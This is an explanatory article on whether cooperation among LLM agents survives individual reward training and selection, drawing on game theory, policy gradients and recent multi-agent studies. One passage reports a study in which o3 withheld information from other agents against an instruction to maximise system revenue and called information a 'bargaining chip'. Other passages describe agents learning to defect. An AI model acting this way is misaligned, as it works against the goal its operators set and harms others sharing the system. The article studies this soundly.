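# Whether cooperation in groups of AI agents survives training and selection on individual members

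## Why individual rewards and group results can conflict

An AI agent is a program, now usually a language model running in a loop, that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents now often operate in groups. Some groups are teams with a common task, and others are separate programs that draw on the same resource. Developers, however, mostly train and score agents individually, and keep or drop them based on those scores. That works as long as what is good for each member is also good for the group. When it isn't, each agent can improve its own score while the group's combined results get worse. Researchers have started to test whether cooperation survives individual training and selection, and whether it helps to train or select the group as a unit.

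*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which many AI assistants built on large language models (LLMs) share an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant works for a different user. It can send requests as fast as possible, which gets its own user's work done sooner, or hold back to help keep the service available. If too many go at full speed, the service slows down for everyone, including the assistants that held back. The assistants are anonymous to each other and have no channel for agreeing on a norm, and they send requests too quickly for users to approve each one. Something similar has already happened with crawlers, programs that collect web pages to train language models, which have sent so much traffic to some small code-hosting sites that the sites went down.

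Game theorists would say that the assistant that holds back cooperates, because it helps the group but makes itself worse off, and that the one that goes at full speed defects, because it helps itself but harms the group. In a social dilemma, each agent has at least some temptation to defect, and in some cases gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

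### What four agents earn

The standard model of this conflict is the public goods game. Each agent has one unit of something valuable. It can put the unit into a common pool (cooperate) or keep it (defect). The pool grows by a factor of k, and every agent gets an equal share, including those that put nothing in. With four agents and k = 2, an agent earns 2 × (number of cooperators) / 4, plus 1 if it defected.

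| Cooperators | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

Each agent gets 2 if all four cooperate and 1 if all four defect. If only one defects, it gets 2.5 and the other three get 1.5 each.

Suppose the choices of three agents are fixed. If the fourth puts its unit into the pool, the unit becomes 2 and the agent gets back a quarter of that, 0.5. If it keeps the unit, it has 1. Defecting therefore gains the agent 0.5 in every row of the table, because its share of what the others put in is the same either way. The other three lose 0.5 each, so the group's total falls by 1.

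The defector gains only 0.5 by defecting, but it ends up 1 ahead of its neighbours because defecting also lowers each neighbour's payoff by 0.5. An agent that learns by comparing its own options responds to the gain of 0.5, while anyone who compares agents and copies the best one responds to the lead of 1.

In a group of n agents, the gain from defecting is 1 − k/n, so it grows with group size. With k = 2, it rises from 0.5 in a group of 4 to about 0.97 in a group of 64. The group still loses 1 in total, but each of the 63 other agents loses only about 0.03, which it would barely notice. The dilemma exists only when k is between 1 and n. Below 1, the pool returns less than agents put in. Above n, each agent gets back more than it contributes, so cooperating is in its own interest.

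An action is strictly dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the other players do. Recent language models tend to choose such actions. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game, and found that they consistently defected when they played a game only once. Because the study tested finished models, it doesn't show whether some stage of training made them less cooperative or whether they worked out the dominant action from the rules.

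Some social dilemmas are less stark. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) separates two reasons to defect, greed and fear. Greed applies when an agent gets more by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating with it. Fear applies when an agent gets less by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too. The four-agent game contains both, since a lone defector gets 2.5 instead of 2, and a lone cooperator gets 0.5 instead of 1. A game with only greed is called Chicken, and a game with only fear is called a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice for an agent that expects the others to cooperate too, so a group that ends up with a bad result has a coordination problem. Its members may only need better reasons to expect cooperation. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coordination failure from free-riding for that reason.

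### What changes when agents meet again

All of this covers a single round. Agents that meet repeatedly can respond to what happened last time, so defecting in one round can lower an agent's payoffs in later ones. The usual model is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each round, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

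Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy for the repeated version. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the opponent did in the previous round. It won an early computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Suppose that after every round there is a 90% chance of another, so that a match lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players can expect 30 points each. A player that always defects against tit-for-tat can expect only 14, from 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining nine. A player that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of about 26. Full cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat unless the chance of another round drops below two thirds, when alternating scores more. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) calls strategies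 like this "partners", meaning that they never defect first and that a player facing them maximises its own payoff by cooperating fully.

The uncertain ending is essential to cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting in that round, so both should defect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

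Even with an uncertain ending, cooperation is only one possible outcome. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that universal defection is also stable. With the numbers above, a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors gets 9, while the defectors get 10 from each other. Cooperation can also break down from within. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a player that always cooperates earns the same 30 as everyone else, so such players can become common by chance. A player that always defects earns 50 points against each of them, so once they make up more than four ninths of the population, a newcomer that always defects outscores the residents. García and van Veelen explain that every equilibrium of the repeated game has a similar path out of it, and in their simulations populations kept moving between cooperative and uncooperative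 states.

Reciprocity also targets defectors much less precisely in a group than in a pair. An agent in the four-agent game that defects to punish one defector takes 0.5 from each of the other three, including any that cooperated. In the games that Willis and colleagues set up, agents could not tell who had defected, since they saw only how many had cooperated in the previous round. Tewolde and colleagues found that the cooperation their models achieved through repetition deteriorated drastically when co-players varied.

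### How training shapes an agent

The players described so far choose strategies by working out which ones will be rewarded. A trained agent does not need to do this, because training can push it towards whatever was rewarded in the past.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains this with a thermostat. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, turns the heater on or off, and gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action at each temperature. At first the policy is nearly random and the temperature swings wildly. After many attempts, the policy is to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

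One common way to make that adjustment is a policy gradient. The textbook version, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out under the name REINFORCE, comes down to this (leaving out the discounting of later steps):

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the policy π, and G is the total reward after the agent took action a in situation s. The ∇ term gives the direction to change those numbers to make the action more likely, and η sets the size of the change. A positive G makes the action more likely and a negative G makes it less likely. In practice people usually subtract a baseline from G, roughly the expected reward, so that only better-than-expected results strengthen a behaviour.

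The formula has no term for other agents, so an action's effect on the rest of the group can enter only through G. Much therefore depends on whose payoff the developer uses for G.

Outside simple games, defection also needs a careful definition. A single request to a shared service is harmless, but habitually sending requests at full speed does damage. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) therefore applies the words "cooperation" and "defection" to whole policies. Because policies can be more or less cooperative, this requires cut-offs on some measure, such as aggressiveness.

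Self-play is reinforcement learning in which an agent's opponents or partners are copies of itself. The method goes back at least to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, and *SPADE* (2026) traces it from there through systems for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II to language models. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple set-up, running two agents from a single model and giving each a prompt for its role. In backgammon one side's gain is the other side's loss, so self-play has no joint result to damage. In a social dilemma, copies that each learn from their own payoff can push each other into defection, which makes the joint result worse.

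Language models go through several stages of training before anyone uses them as agents. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of web writing. The resulting model is fluent but converses oddly. When Lambert gives one the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplies the right name and then drifts into senators and gambling legislation. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate selected examples of good answers. The next stage is preference or reward optimisation, in which people or other models compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that is preferred. They may train a separate reward model on the comparisons and apply reinforcement learning, or train the model directly on the pairs. A newer variant bases the reward on an automatic check, such as whether the answer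 to a maths problem is correct. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

Lambert notes that in the standard preference stage, an episode is typically one prompt and one answer, and the answer does not affect the next prompt. No second agent reacts to what the model did, so a model can complete this stage without any reward that depends on how it treats others over time.

### Where the pressure falls

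Individual pressure is any training or selection step that rewards, copies or removes an agent according to its own score. The most direct form is reinforcement learning on the agent's own payoff in a social dilemma. General post-training is less direct, since the developers want better answers and may never have thought about social dilemmas, but it can still change how a model treats others. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) looks for such changes by comparing saved versions of the same model from successive stages of training.

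Copying can change a population of agents without training any of them. Users who hear that someone else's assistant gets better results may switch to that model or borrow its instructions. An operator can also change the population by removing the agents that score worst or seem to contribute little.

Discussions of these pressures often run together three separate questions: who receives the reward, who gets copied or discarded, and who acts.

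If a developer trains each member of the four-agent game on the group's average payoff instead of its own, an agent that defects while the others cooperate lowers its reward from 2 to 1.75. Defecting also lowers its reward by 0.25 in every other row of the table. Training then favours cooperation, although the game is the same and each agent still chooses alone.

Cooperation may spread or decline depending on whether selection acts on individuals or groups, even when the payoffs are the same. For example, one group might have three cooperators and one defector, and another might have one cooperator and three defectors. Across all eight agents, defectors earn 1.75 on average and cooperators 1.25, so copying successful individuals spreads defection. But the first group earns 7 in total and the second only 5. If a copy of the first group replaces the second, the number of cooperators rises from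 four to six. Similarly, in earlier language-model experiments cited in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), prompts that evolve under individual selection collapse into defection, while group selection keeps them prosocial.

Whether there is a dilemma depends on who chooses the moves. If one controller sets all four moves to get the highest total, there is no dilemma, because it would choose a total of 8 over 7. Four copies of one model are a less clear case. They share the same parameters, so a training step changes all of them together, but each copy makes its own choice and may collect its own reward.

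Real systems can mix these units. A developer might train a team on its total result and later, to save money, cut the member with the lowest individual score. The group is then the unit of reward and the individual the unit of selection. In the four-agent game with one defector, that cut would remove a cooperator.

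## How cooperation in a group of agents is measured

A report that a group of agents "stayed cooperative" could mean that its members cooperate with each other now, that they still do well when a defector turns up, or that they go on cooperating after further training or selection. A group can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. In the four-agent game, four agents that always cooperate earn the highest possible total, but a defector that replaces one of them profits at the others' expense. Four agents that always defect earn the lowest total, but nobody can exploit them because there is nothing to take from them. These results don't show what either group would do after more training.

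### How much a group cooperates

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, the share of all choices that are cooperative. In the four-agent game, the group's total is 4 plus the number of cooperators, so the rate determines the total.

Welfare is the sum of all members' payoffs, added up over every round if the game repeats. Totals from different games aren't comparable, so Willis and colleagues rescale them into welfare efficiency:

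$$\tilde{W} = \frac{W - W_{\min}}{W_{\max} - W_{\min}}$$

W is the group's welfare, and the other two terms are the lowest and highest welfare that any combination of choices could produce. With one defector in the four-agent game, welfare efficiency is (7 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.75. The cooperation rate is also 0.75, but the two match only because every contribution in this game adds the same amount to welfare.

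Cooperation rate and welfare efficiency can differ in the collective risk game, which Willis and colleagues also use. Each agent either contributes its unit or keeps it, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. With four agents, two contributors produce a total of 10. Four contributors produce only 8, because the two extra contributions don't raise anyone's payoff. A lone contributor produces 3, less than the 4 the group gets if nobody contributes. A group with a cooperation rate of 100% therefore has a welfare efficiency of only (8 − 3)/(10 − 3) ≈ 0.71.

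The cooperation rate also doesn't distinguish principled agents from random ones. Four agents that flip coins cooperate half the time, and so does a group of two committed cooperators and two committed defectors. Liu and colleagues partly address this by varying the payoffs and checking whether the rate falls as agents have to give up more to cooperate, since the rate for coin-flippers would stay the same.

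Neither measure shows who gets what, or for how long. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argued that no single number can track a group with mixed incentives, and proposed four. Their agents collected apples in a simple video game. Apples grew back faster when other apples were nearby, and never grew back in a patch that the agents had stripped bare. Agents could also "tag" each other, which put the victim out of the game for 25 steps. The four measures are efficiency (U), equality (E), sustainability (S) and peace (P):

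$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}\right] \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$$

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\right] \qquad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_i \sum_t I(o^i_t)\right]}{T}$$

N is the number of agents, T the number of time steps, and Rⁱ the total reward of agent i. Efficiency is the group's reward per step. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and falls as the gaps between their rewards grow. For sustainability, tⁱ is the average time at which agent i collects its rewards, so sustainability is low if the apples run out early. In the peace formula, I is 1 whenever an agent is in time-out, so P is the average number of agents not in time-out.

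In the four-agent game, the first two behave like this:

| Cooperators | Group total | Welfare efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Equality is perfect both when everyone cooperates and when everyone defects, so it means little without the group's total earnings. Sustainability is the average round in which agents earn something. It is not useful here, because every agent earns something in every round and the average is always the middle of the game. It is useful only in games with a resource that can run out.

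Perolat and colleagues show why it helps to track several measures. For roughly the first 900 training episodes, their agents moved mostly at random, and the group's total harvest was close to the highest it would ever reach. Then the agents learned to harvest quickly and stripped the map, until they were collecting less than half as many apples as at the start. After about 1,500 episodes, the total recovered and slightly passed its starting level. It recovered because the agents had learned to tag each other, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment, and the peace measure fell steadily as the total rose. Someone who looked only at the total would mistake this for restraint.

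Group totals can also hide unequal shares in newer work with language models. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared pool of $120. Whatever the agents left in the pool doubled each round, up to the original $120, and the pool collapsed if they left less than $12. In one version, a "boss" chose how much to take after seeing what the three "workers" had taken. Groups of GPT-5 agents survived all 12 rounds in every run, with or without a boss. Their total payoff was 925 without a boss and 942 with one, so the boss did no harm by that measure. But it took 37% of what the workers left each round, compared with 20% if it had taken an equal share of the sustainable harvest. With several other models, the boss wrecked the pool, which lowered the total payoff.

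Papers also define "efficiency" differently. In Borah, it is the group's harvest divided by the largest sustainable harvest, capped at 1. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) uses a similar ratio without the cap, so it goes above 1 when agents over-harvest. Both differ from welfare efficiency. In Borah's game, agents also earn from what they leave in the pool, so GPT-4o groups without a boss had a higher total payoff than GPT-5 groups (1,052 against 925) but a lower efficiency (0.81 against 1).

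Definitions of survival also vary. The uncapped ratio is paired with a survival time that ends as soon as one agent starves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a looser score, which counts a community as surviving if at least one member is still active at the end. Its stricter score fails any run in which an agent drops out through poverty, but members the group deliberately removed don't count against it. A group could therefore shrink and still pass either test.

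Combining the measures into one score can again hide a large change in one of them. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a combined score for GovSim, a widely used simulation in which language-model agents share a resource for up to 12 months. Survival time, survival rate and over-use each have a weight of a quarter, and total gain and equality each have a weight of an eighth. If equality fell from 1 to 0.6, the combined score would drop by only 0.05.

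### What happens when some members defect

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows how strong the temptation to defect is. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define it with two curves. Suppose ℓ of the other agents cooperate. One curve gives an agent's payoff if it cooperates too, and the other its payoff if it defects. For the four-agent game these are

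$$R_c(\ell+1) = \frac{\ell+1}{2} \qquad R_d(\ell) = \frac{\ell}{2} + 1$$

These payoffs are parallel lines when plotted against ℓ, and the defection line is always 0.5 higher. In a stag hunt the lines cross, because cooperating has the higher payoff once enough others do it, so the diagram shows how many cooperators a group needs before cooperation sustains itself.

The diagram also shows the minimum viable coalition, the smallest number of cooperators who each earn more than if everyone defected. In the four-agent game it is three, because two cooperators each earn 1, the same as if everyone defected. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that dilemmas with a larger minimum coalition generally take more coordination to solve.

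A video game has no formula for either curve, so Hughes and colleagues measured them by forcing agents' behaviour. In their apple-harvesting game, for example, they made some agents unable to pick apples in sparse patches, trained the whole group, and recorded what the restrained and unrestrained agents earned. The results showed that the game was a dilemma, but not whether a particular group of agents would give in to the temptation to pick from sparse patches, which depends on the agents.

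Willis and colleagues told each model to be either "Collective" or "Selfish" (or one of three synonyms for each), then had it write a strategy in plain language and turn that strategy into a program that plays in the model's place. They generated 512 programs for each model, attitude and game, and tested the programs themselves by working out what each would do in every situation it could face.

This is feasible because a program receives only the number of opponents that cooperated in each round. With three opponents, each round has four possible observations, so there is 1 possible history before round 1, 4 before round 2, 16 before round 3, and so on up to 4,096 before round 7, for a total of 5,461. Some programs act partly at random, so the researchers ran each one 30 times on every history and recorded how often it cooperated. These 5,461 cooperation rates are the strategy's fingerprint.

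In the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's Collective programs cooperated in 68% of cases and its Selfish programs in 8%. GPT-5.4 Mini's results were almost the same, at 67% and 9%. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, at 39% and 14%. Its typical Collective program came close to cooperating only if all three opponents had just cooperated, while those of the other two models came closer to cooperating if at least one had. The word used to ask for cooperation also affected the programs. In a game about harvesting a shared stock, all three models' programs written under "collective" were closer to the Selfish programs than to those written under "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

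The averages can be misleading because three quarters of the histories come just before the final round, when Selfish programs nearly always defect, as theory predicts. Gemini's Selfish programs cooperated far more than the other models' in every earlier round, but this barely shows in the average. The method also weights every history equally, including ones that would hardly ever come up in play.

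The researchers then had the same programs play each other in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They mixed a single model's Collective and Selfish programs in varying proportions, drew 200 groups for each mixture and had each group play 20 rounds. Every model's welfare efficiency fell as the Selfish share grew, but the share at which it dropped differed between models. In the public goods game, the welfare efficiency of Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the Collective share fell to around 40%, and GPT groups with a Selfish majority earned close to the lowest possible total. Gemini groups earned a good total even when every program was Selfish. In the collective risk game, Claude groups needed about 40% Collective programs to do well, GPT groups 45% and Gemini groups 50%.

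Gemini's result in the public goods game is weaker evidence of resistance to selfish members than it seems. Its Selfish programs are much more likely than the other models' to open with cooperation, so its groups weren't facing very selfish members. The sweep's results depend on both how a model's cooperators cope with defectors and how the model interprets the word "selfish". Adding a program that always defects would separate the two.

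Group size made a large difference in the shared-stock game. With four players, Gemini groups did well at any mixture, but with 64 players even a group entirely of Collective programs reached a welfare efficiency of only 50%. A test on four agents would have missed this drop. Comparing sizes is harder in the public goods game, because Willis and colleagues kept k at 2, so the gain from defecting grew with the group.

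### Unfamiliar partners

In the sweep, each model's programs only met programs from the same model. Agents that have trained together may also have learned little more than each other's habits. Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, addresses this by testing agents with unfamiliar players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) set out the method, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 environments and 250 test scenarios. Agents can train in an environment for as long as their developers like, and are then tested in it with some players who are bots they have never met. In "resident" scenarios, the tested agents outnumber the bots, which shows whether their cooperation withstands a few outsiders. In "visitor" scenarios, the bots are the majority, and the test is often whether a newcomer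 can pick up the local conventions.

The main score is the average return of the tested agents, excluding the bots. In the four-agent game, opposite behaviour can produce the same score. Three cooperators playing with a bot that defects earn 1.5 each, and so do three defectors playing with a bot that cooperates. Only the bot's payoff differs, at 2.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Agapiou and colleagues suggest the bots' average return as a secondary measure, since it may indicate how the trained agents would affect people.

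The leaderboard of a public contest using Melting Pot did not rank entries by how cooperative they were. The entries played 51 unseen scenarios, each of which the organisers had labelled with the social skills it called for, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated how well each entry did when a skill was needed and when none was. The top entries had their biggest advantage where no cooperation was needed, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The winner had used a hard-coded policy written for the particular environments. The estimates are rough, since few scenarios called for some of the skills, but they are good enough to support this conclusion about the leaderboard. A later contest applied the same idea to language-model agents, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities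 of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that few of them did well across very different settings.

### Training an opponent to find the weakness

Tests with held-out partners only show how agents cope with the strangers that the testers chose to include. An exploitability test instead measures how badly a policy does against its worst-case opponent. Computing this exactly requires working through every possible course of the game, which is infeasible for large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead trained an opponent with search and reinforcement learning. They found that it could learn to exploit even an agent of the AlphaZero type, a family of programs known for strong play at chess and Go.

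The test for a cooperative group is to freeze its members so that they stop learning, add a new agent, and train that agent only on its own payoff. If three frozen agents in the four-agent game always cooperate, the newcomer learns to defect and earns 2.5 a round. Suppose instead that the game repeats, with a 90% chance of another round each time, and that the three cooperate only if everyone cooperated in the previous round. A newcomer that always defects gets 2.5 once and then 1 per round, for an expected total of 11.5. One that always cooperates has an expected total of 20. The newcomer therefore does best by cooperating and cannot gain by exploiting the group.

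Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, measures the damage with a free-ride factor:

$$\rho = \frac{N \sum_{i \in D} u_i}{n_D \sum_i u_i}$$

D is the set of defectors, n_D is how many there are, and u is what each agent ends up with. A factor of 1 means the defectors got a fair share, and a factor of N means a lone defector took everything. A lone defector in the four-agent game has a factor of 4 × 2.5 / 7, or about 1.43. Savcı's own game, in which six agents compete for a resource, can produce much higher factors. One team that shared the resource almost perfectly evenly and wasted none of it had a factor of 6 once a trained defector joined.

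A trained opponent gives only a lower bound on the damage an opponent could do, because a better one might do more. In some of Savcı's tests, a simple script that always grabbed the resource took more than the trained defector did. The trained defector had learned that the team would retaliate, so it grabbed only near the end of the game. The script ignored the retaliation and kept grabbing. Savcı therefore runs both tests and reports the worse result. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of test on language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, and point out that a worst-case guarantee isn't easy even to define in games where both sides can gain.

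Agents can also get a good score for undesirable reasons, as the universal defectors above do. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes how agents in the seven-player board game Diplomacy could be hard to exploit without being strong players, if they all made pre-arranged moves and ganged up on anyone who deviated.

### Unable or unwilling

None of these measures distinguishes an agent that is unwilling to cooperate from one that misunderstood the rules or didn't know what to do. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two. The experiment isn't a social dilemma, since an agent loses nothing by helping.

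Ten copies of a model play a game for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information. It always has two tasks that each need four pieces, and a public directory shows who holds what. Agents can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks for free, and they keep a copy of what they send. An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, but every agent is instructed to maximise the whole system's revenue. A simple program that always asks, sends and submits completes about 204 tasks.

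Yadav and colleagues tested eight models released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that ceiling, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, and the larger o3 reached 17%. General ability, as measured by a popular chatbot ranking, did not predict the results.

Two further conditions each automated one half of the exchange. In one, the system sent every necessary request, so agents only had to answer, which tests their willingness. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so agents only had to ask and submit, which tests their ability.

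| Model | Normal play | Requests automated (willingness) | Replies automated (ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |

On this reading, o3 could do the work but withheld information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but did the work poorly. o3's private reasoning is consistent with this. In 39% of its recorded thoughts, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it described one piece of information as a bargaining chip. The figure was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

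The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to cooperate is weaker. In normal play it answered about 95% of requests. Its output fell by two thirds when the system made the requests automatically, which should only have made the task easier. The many automatic requests may have confused it, in which case this condition isn't a clean test of willingness.

Yadav and colleagues also tried a remedy for each failure. For inability, they told the agents the best policy, which was to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit at once. For unwillingness, they gave the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the ceiling, while the explicit policy raised it by 83%. GPT-4.1-mini gained 64% from the policy and 20% from the bonus. Both results fit the diagnoses. But GPT-5-mini, which had looked unwilling, gained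 more from the policy (99%) than from the bonus (75%), and so did o3-mini (25% against 20%). Telling a reluctant model to send what others ask for may also make it more willing, so the remedies don't cleanly separate the two failures.

### Testing whether cooperation lasts

The measures above describe a group at one moment. To show that cooperation survived training or selection, researchers need to take the same measurements before and after, in the same games with the same payoffs.

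Liu and colleagues come closest for language models. They tested three saved versions from each of seven model families on the same 84 payoff settings across seven games, both in single decisions and in 200-round matches between copies. In a match between copies, switching to a later version changes the player, its partners and their shared history all at once, so the researchers also gave different versions identical records of past play and compared their next choices. If two versions respond alike to the same record but their matches against their own copies end differently, small early differences must have built up over the match.

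The design doesn't test resistance to exploitation, since no version faces an opponent trained to exploit it. It also compares models that developers had already released, and their training data and methods changed together from one stage to the next.

A fuller test would start with a cooperative group, measure how much it cooperates and how well it resists exploitation, apply a single pressure, such as a fixed amount of reinforcement learning on each member's own payoff, and measure both again. A second group would get the same amount of training on an unrelated task, because any further training might shift behaviour. A new exploiting opponent would have to be trained against the changed group, since the earlier one would have learned to exploit only the old weaknesses. If cooperation had fallen, automating part of the task, as Yadav and colleagues did, would help to show whether the agents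 had become less willing to cooperate or less able to. The test would also need several measurements after the pressure is applied. In the apple game, measuring after 900 episodes, after 1,500 and much later would have led to three different conclusions.

Testing each agent's behavior is not enough when agents can be copied or removed. Suppose the four-agent group has one defector, which earns the most, and the operator replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. The remaining agents behave as they did before, so testing each one would show no loss of cooperation, but the group's total has dropped from 7 to 6. A test of whether cooperation is retained has to record both who is in the group and how each member behaves. Biologists use the Price equation to separate these two sources of change.

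## How training on individual reward produces defection

Reinforcement learning on each agent's own payoff changes how the agents behave without replacing any of them. In the four-agent game, a short calculation gives the direction of that change.

### The gradient in the four-agent game

Let agent i cooperate with probability pᵢ. Its expected payoff is its share of the multiplied pool plus whatever it kept:

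$$u_i = \frac{k}{n}\sum_{j} p_j + 1 - p_i$$

A policy gradient moves pᵢ in whichever direction raises uᵢ, so we need to know how uᵢ responds to a small change in pᵢ:

$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial p_i} = \frac{k}{n} - 1 = \frac{2}{4} - 1 = -0.5$$

The other agents' probabilities don't appear in this derivative because they affect how much agent i earns, but not whether it would earn more by cooperating less. Agent i therefore moves towards defection whatever the others do, and so do the other three agents. The group's total earnings have a derivative of k − 1 = 1, so for any k between 1 and n, each agent's gradient points in the opposite direction to the group's.

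Suppose all four agents start out cooperating 90% of the time, which earns each of them 1.9. An agent that dropped to 80% while the others stayed at 90% would earn 1.95, so training on individual reward pushes each agent to cooperate less. But all four make the same update, and each ends up with 1.8. This continues until nobody cooperates and each earns 1.

The speed of the decline depends on where the agents start. A neural network usually computes an unbounded number θ and converts it to the probability pᵢ with a sigmoid function. The gradient on θ is then −0.5 × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is −0.125 for an agent that cooperates half the time but only about −0.005 for one that cooperates 99% of the time. An agent that almost never defects has almost no chance to learn that defecting earns more reward. Training could therefore seem harmless for a long time before a very cooperative agent started to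 change.

### Why repetition doesn't solve the problem

In a repeated game, cooperating can also benefit a player by changing what its partner does next. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) work out how responsive the partner has to be for cooperation to be worthwhile. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player that cooperates loses c, and its partner gains a larger amount b. Each player has one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. The first probability minus the second, r, measures reciprocity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for any player that ignores what its partner did, including one that always cooperates.

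Let x₁ be the share of rounds in which player 1 cooperates over a long match. Player 2 cooperates at some base rate q₂, plus r₂ for every unit of x₁, so player 1's average payoff per round is

$$b\,(q_2 + r_2 x_1) - c\,x_1$$

and its derivative with respect to x₁ is br₂ − c. Cooperating more pays only if the partner's reciprocity is greater than c/b. If the partner doesn't respond at all, the derivative is −c, just as in a single round. A learner that meets an unconditional cooperator therefore learns to defect, and so does one that meets an unconditional defector.

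The same reasoning applies to the four-agent game, where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises each of the other three agents' payoffs by 0.5. If all three respond to this agent with reciprocity r (ignoring their responses to each other), it gets back 1.5r, which is more than it gave up only if r is above one third. If just one of them responds, the agent gets back at most 0.5, so it can at best break even.

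Agents with random starting strategies do not reciprocate on average, because they are as likely to cooperate more after a defection as after cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin drew strategies at random for a game in which cooperating gave the other player twice what the cooperator gave up. At the start, the gradient pushed every possible strategy towards less cooperation. Cooperating would have earned an agent more if everyone had been playing tit-for-tat, but agents got no reward for moving towards tit-for-tat.

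### Learning alongside other learners

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write out the update that an independent learner makes:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta \, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

V¹ is agent 1's expected total reward given both agents' policies, and δ is the step size. The formula treats θ², agent 2's policy, as a fixed part of the environment, although agent 2 is updating it at the same time. Agent 1's environment is therefore non-stationary, meaning that it changes while the agent learns.

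In the four-agent game, non-stationarity affects only the payoffs. Each agent's update would have earned it 1.95 if the others had not changed, but it earned 1.8 because they updated too. In a repeated game, non-stationarity can also change which policy is best to learn. A partner's reciprocity may be above c/b early in training and fall below it later, after which defecting earns more than cooperating. The formula also omits the effect of agent 1's current defections on what agent 2 learns.

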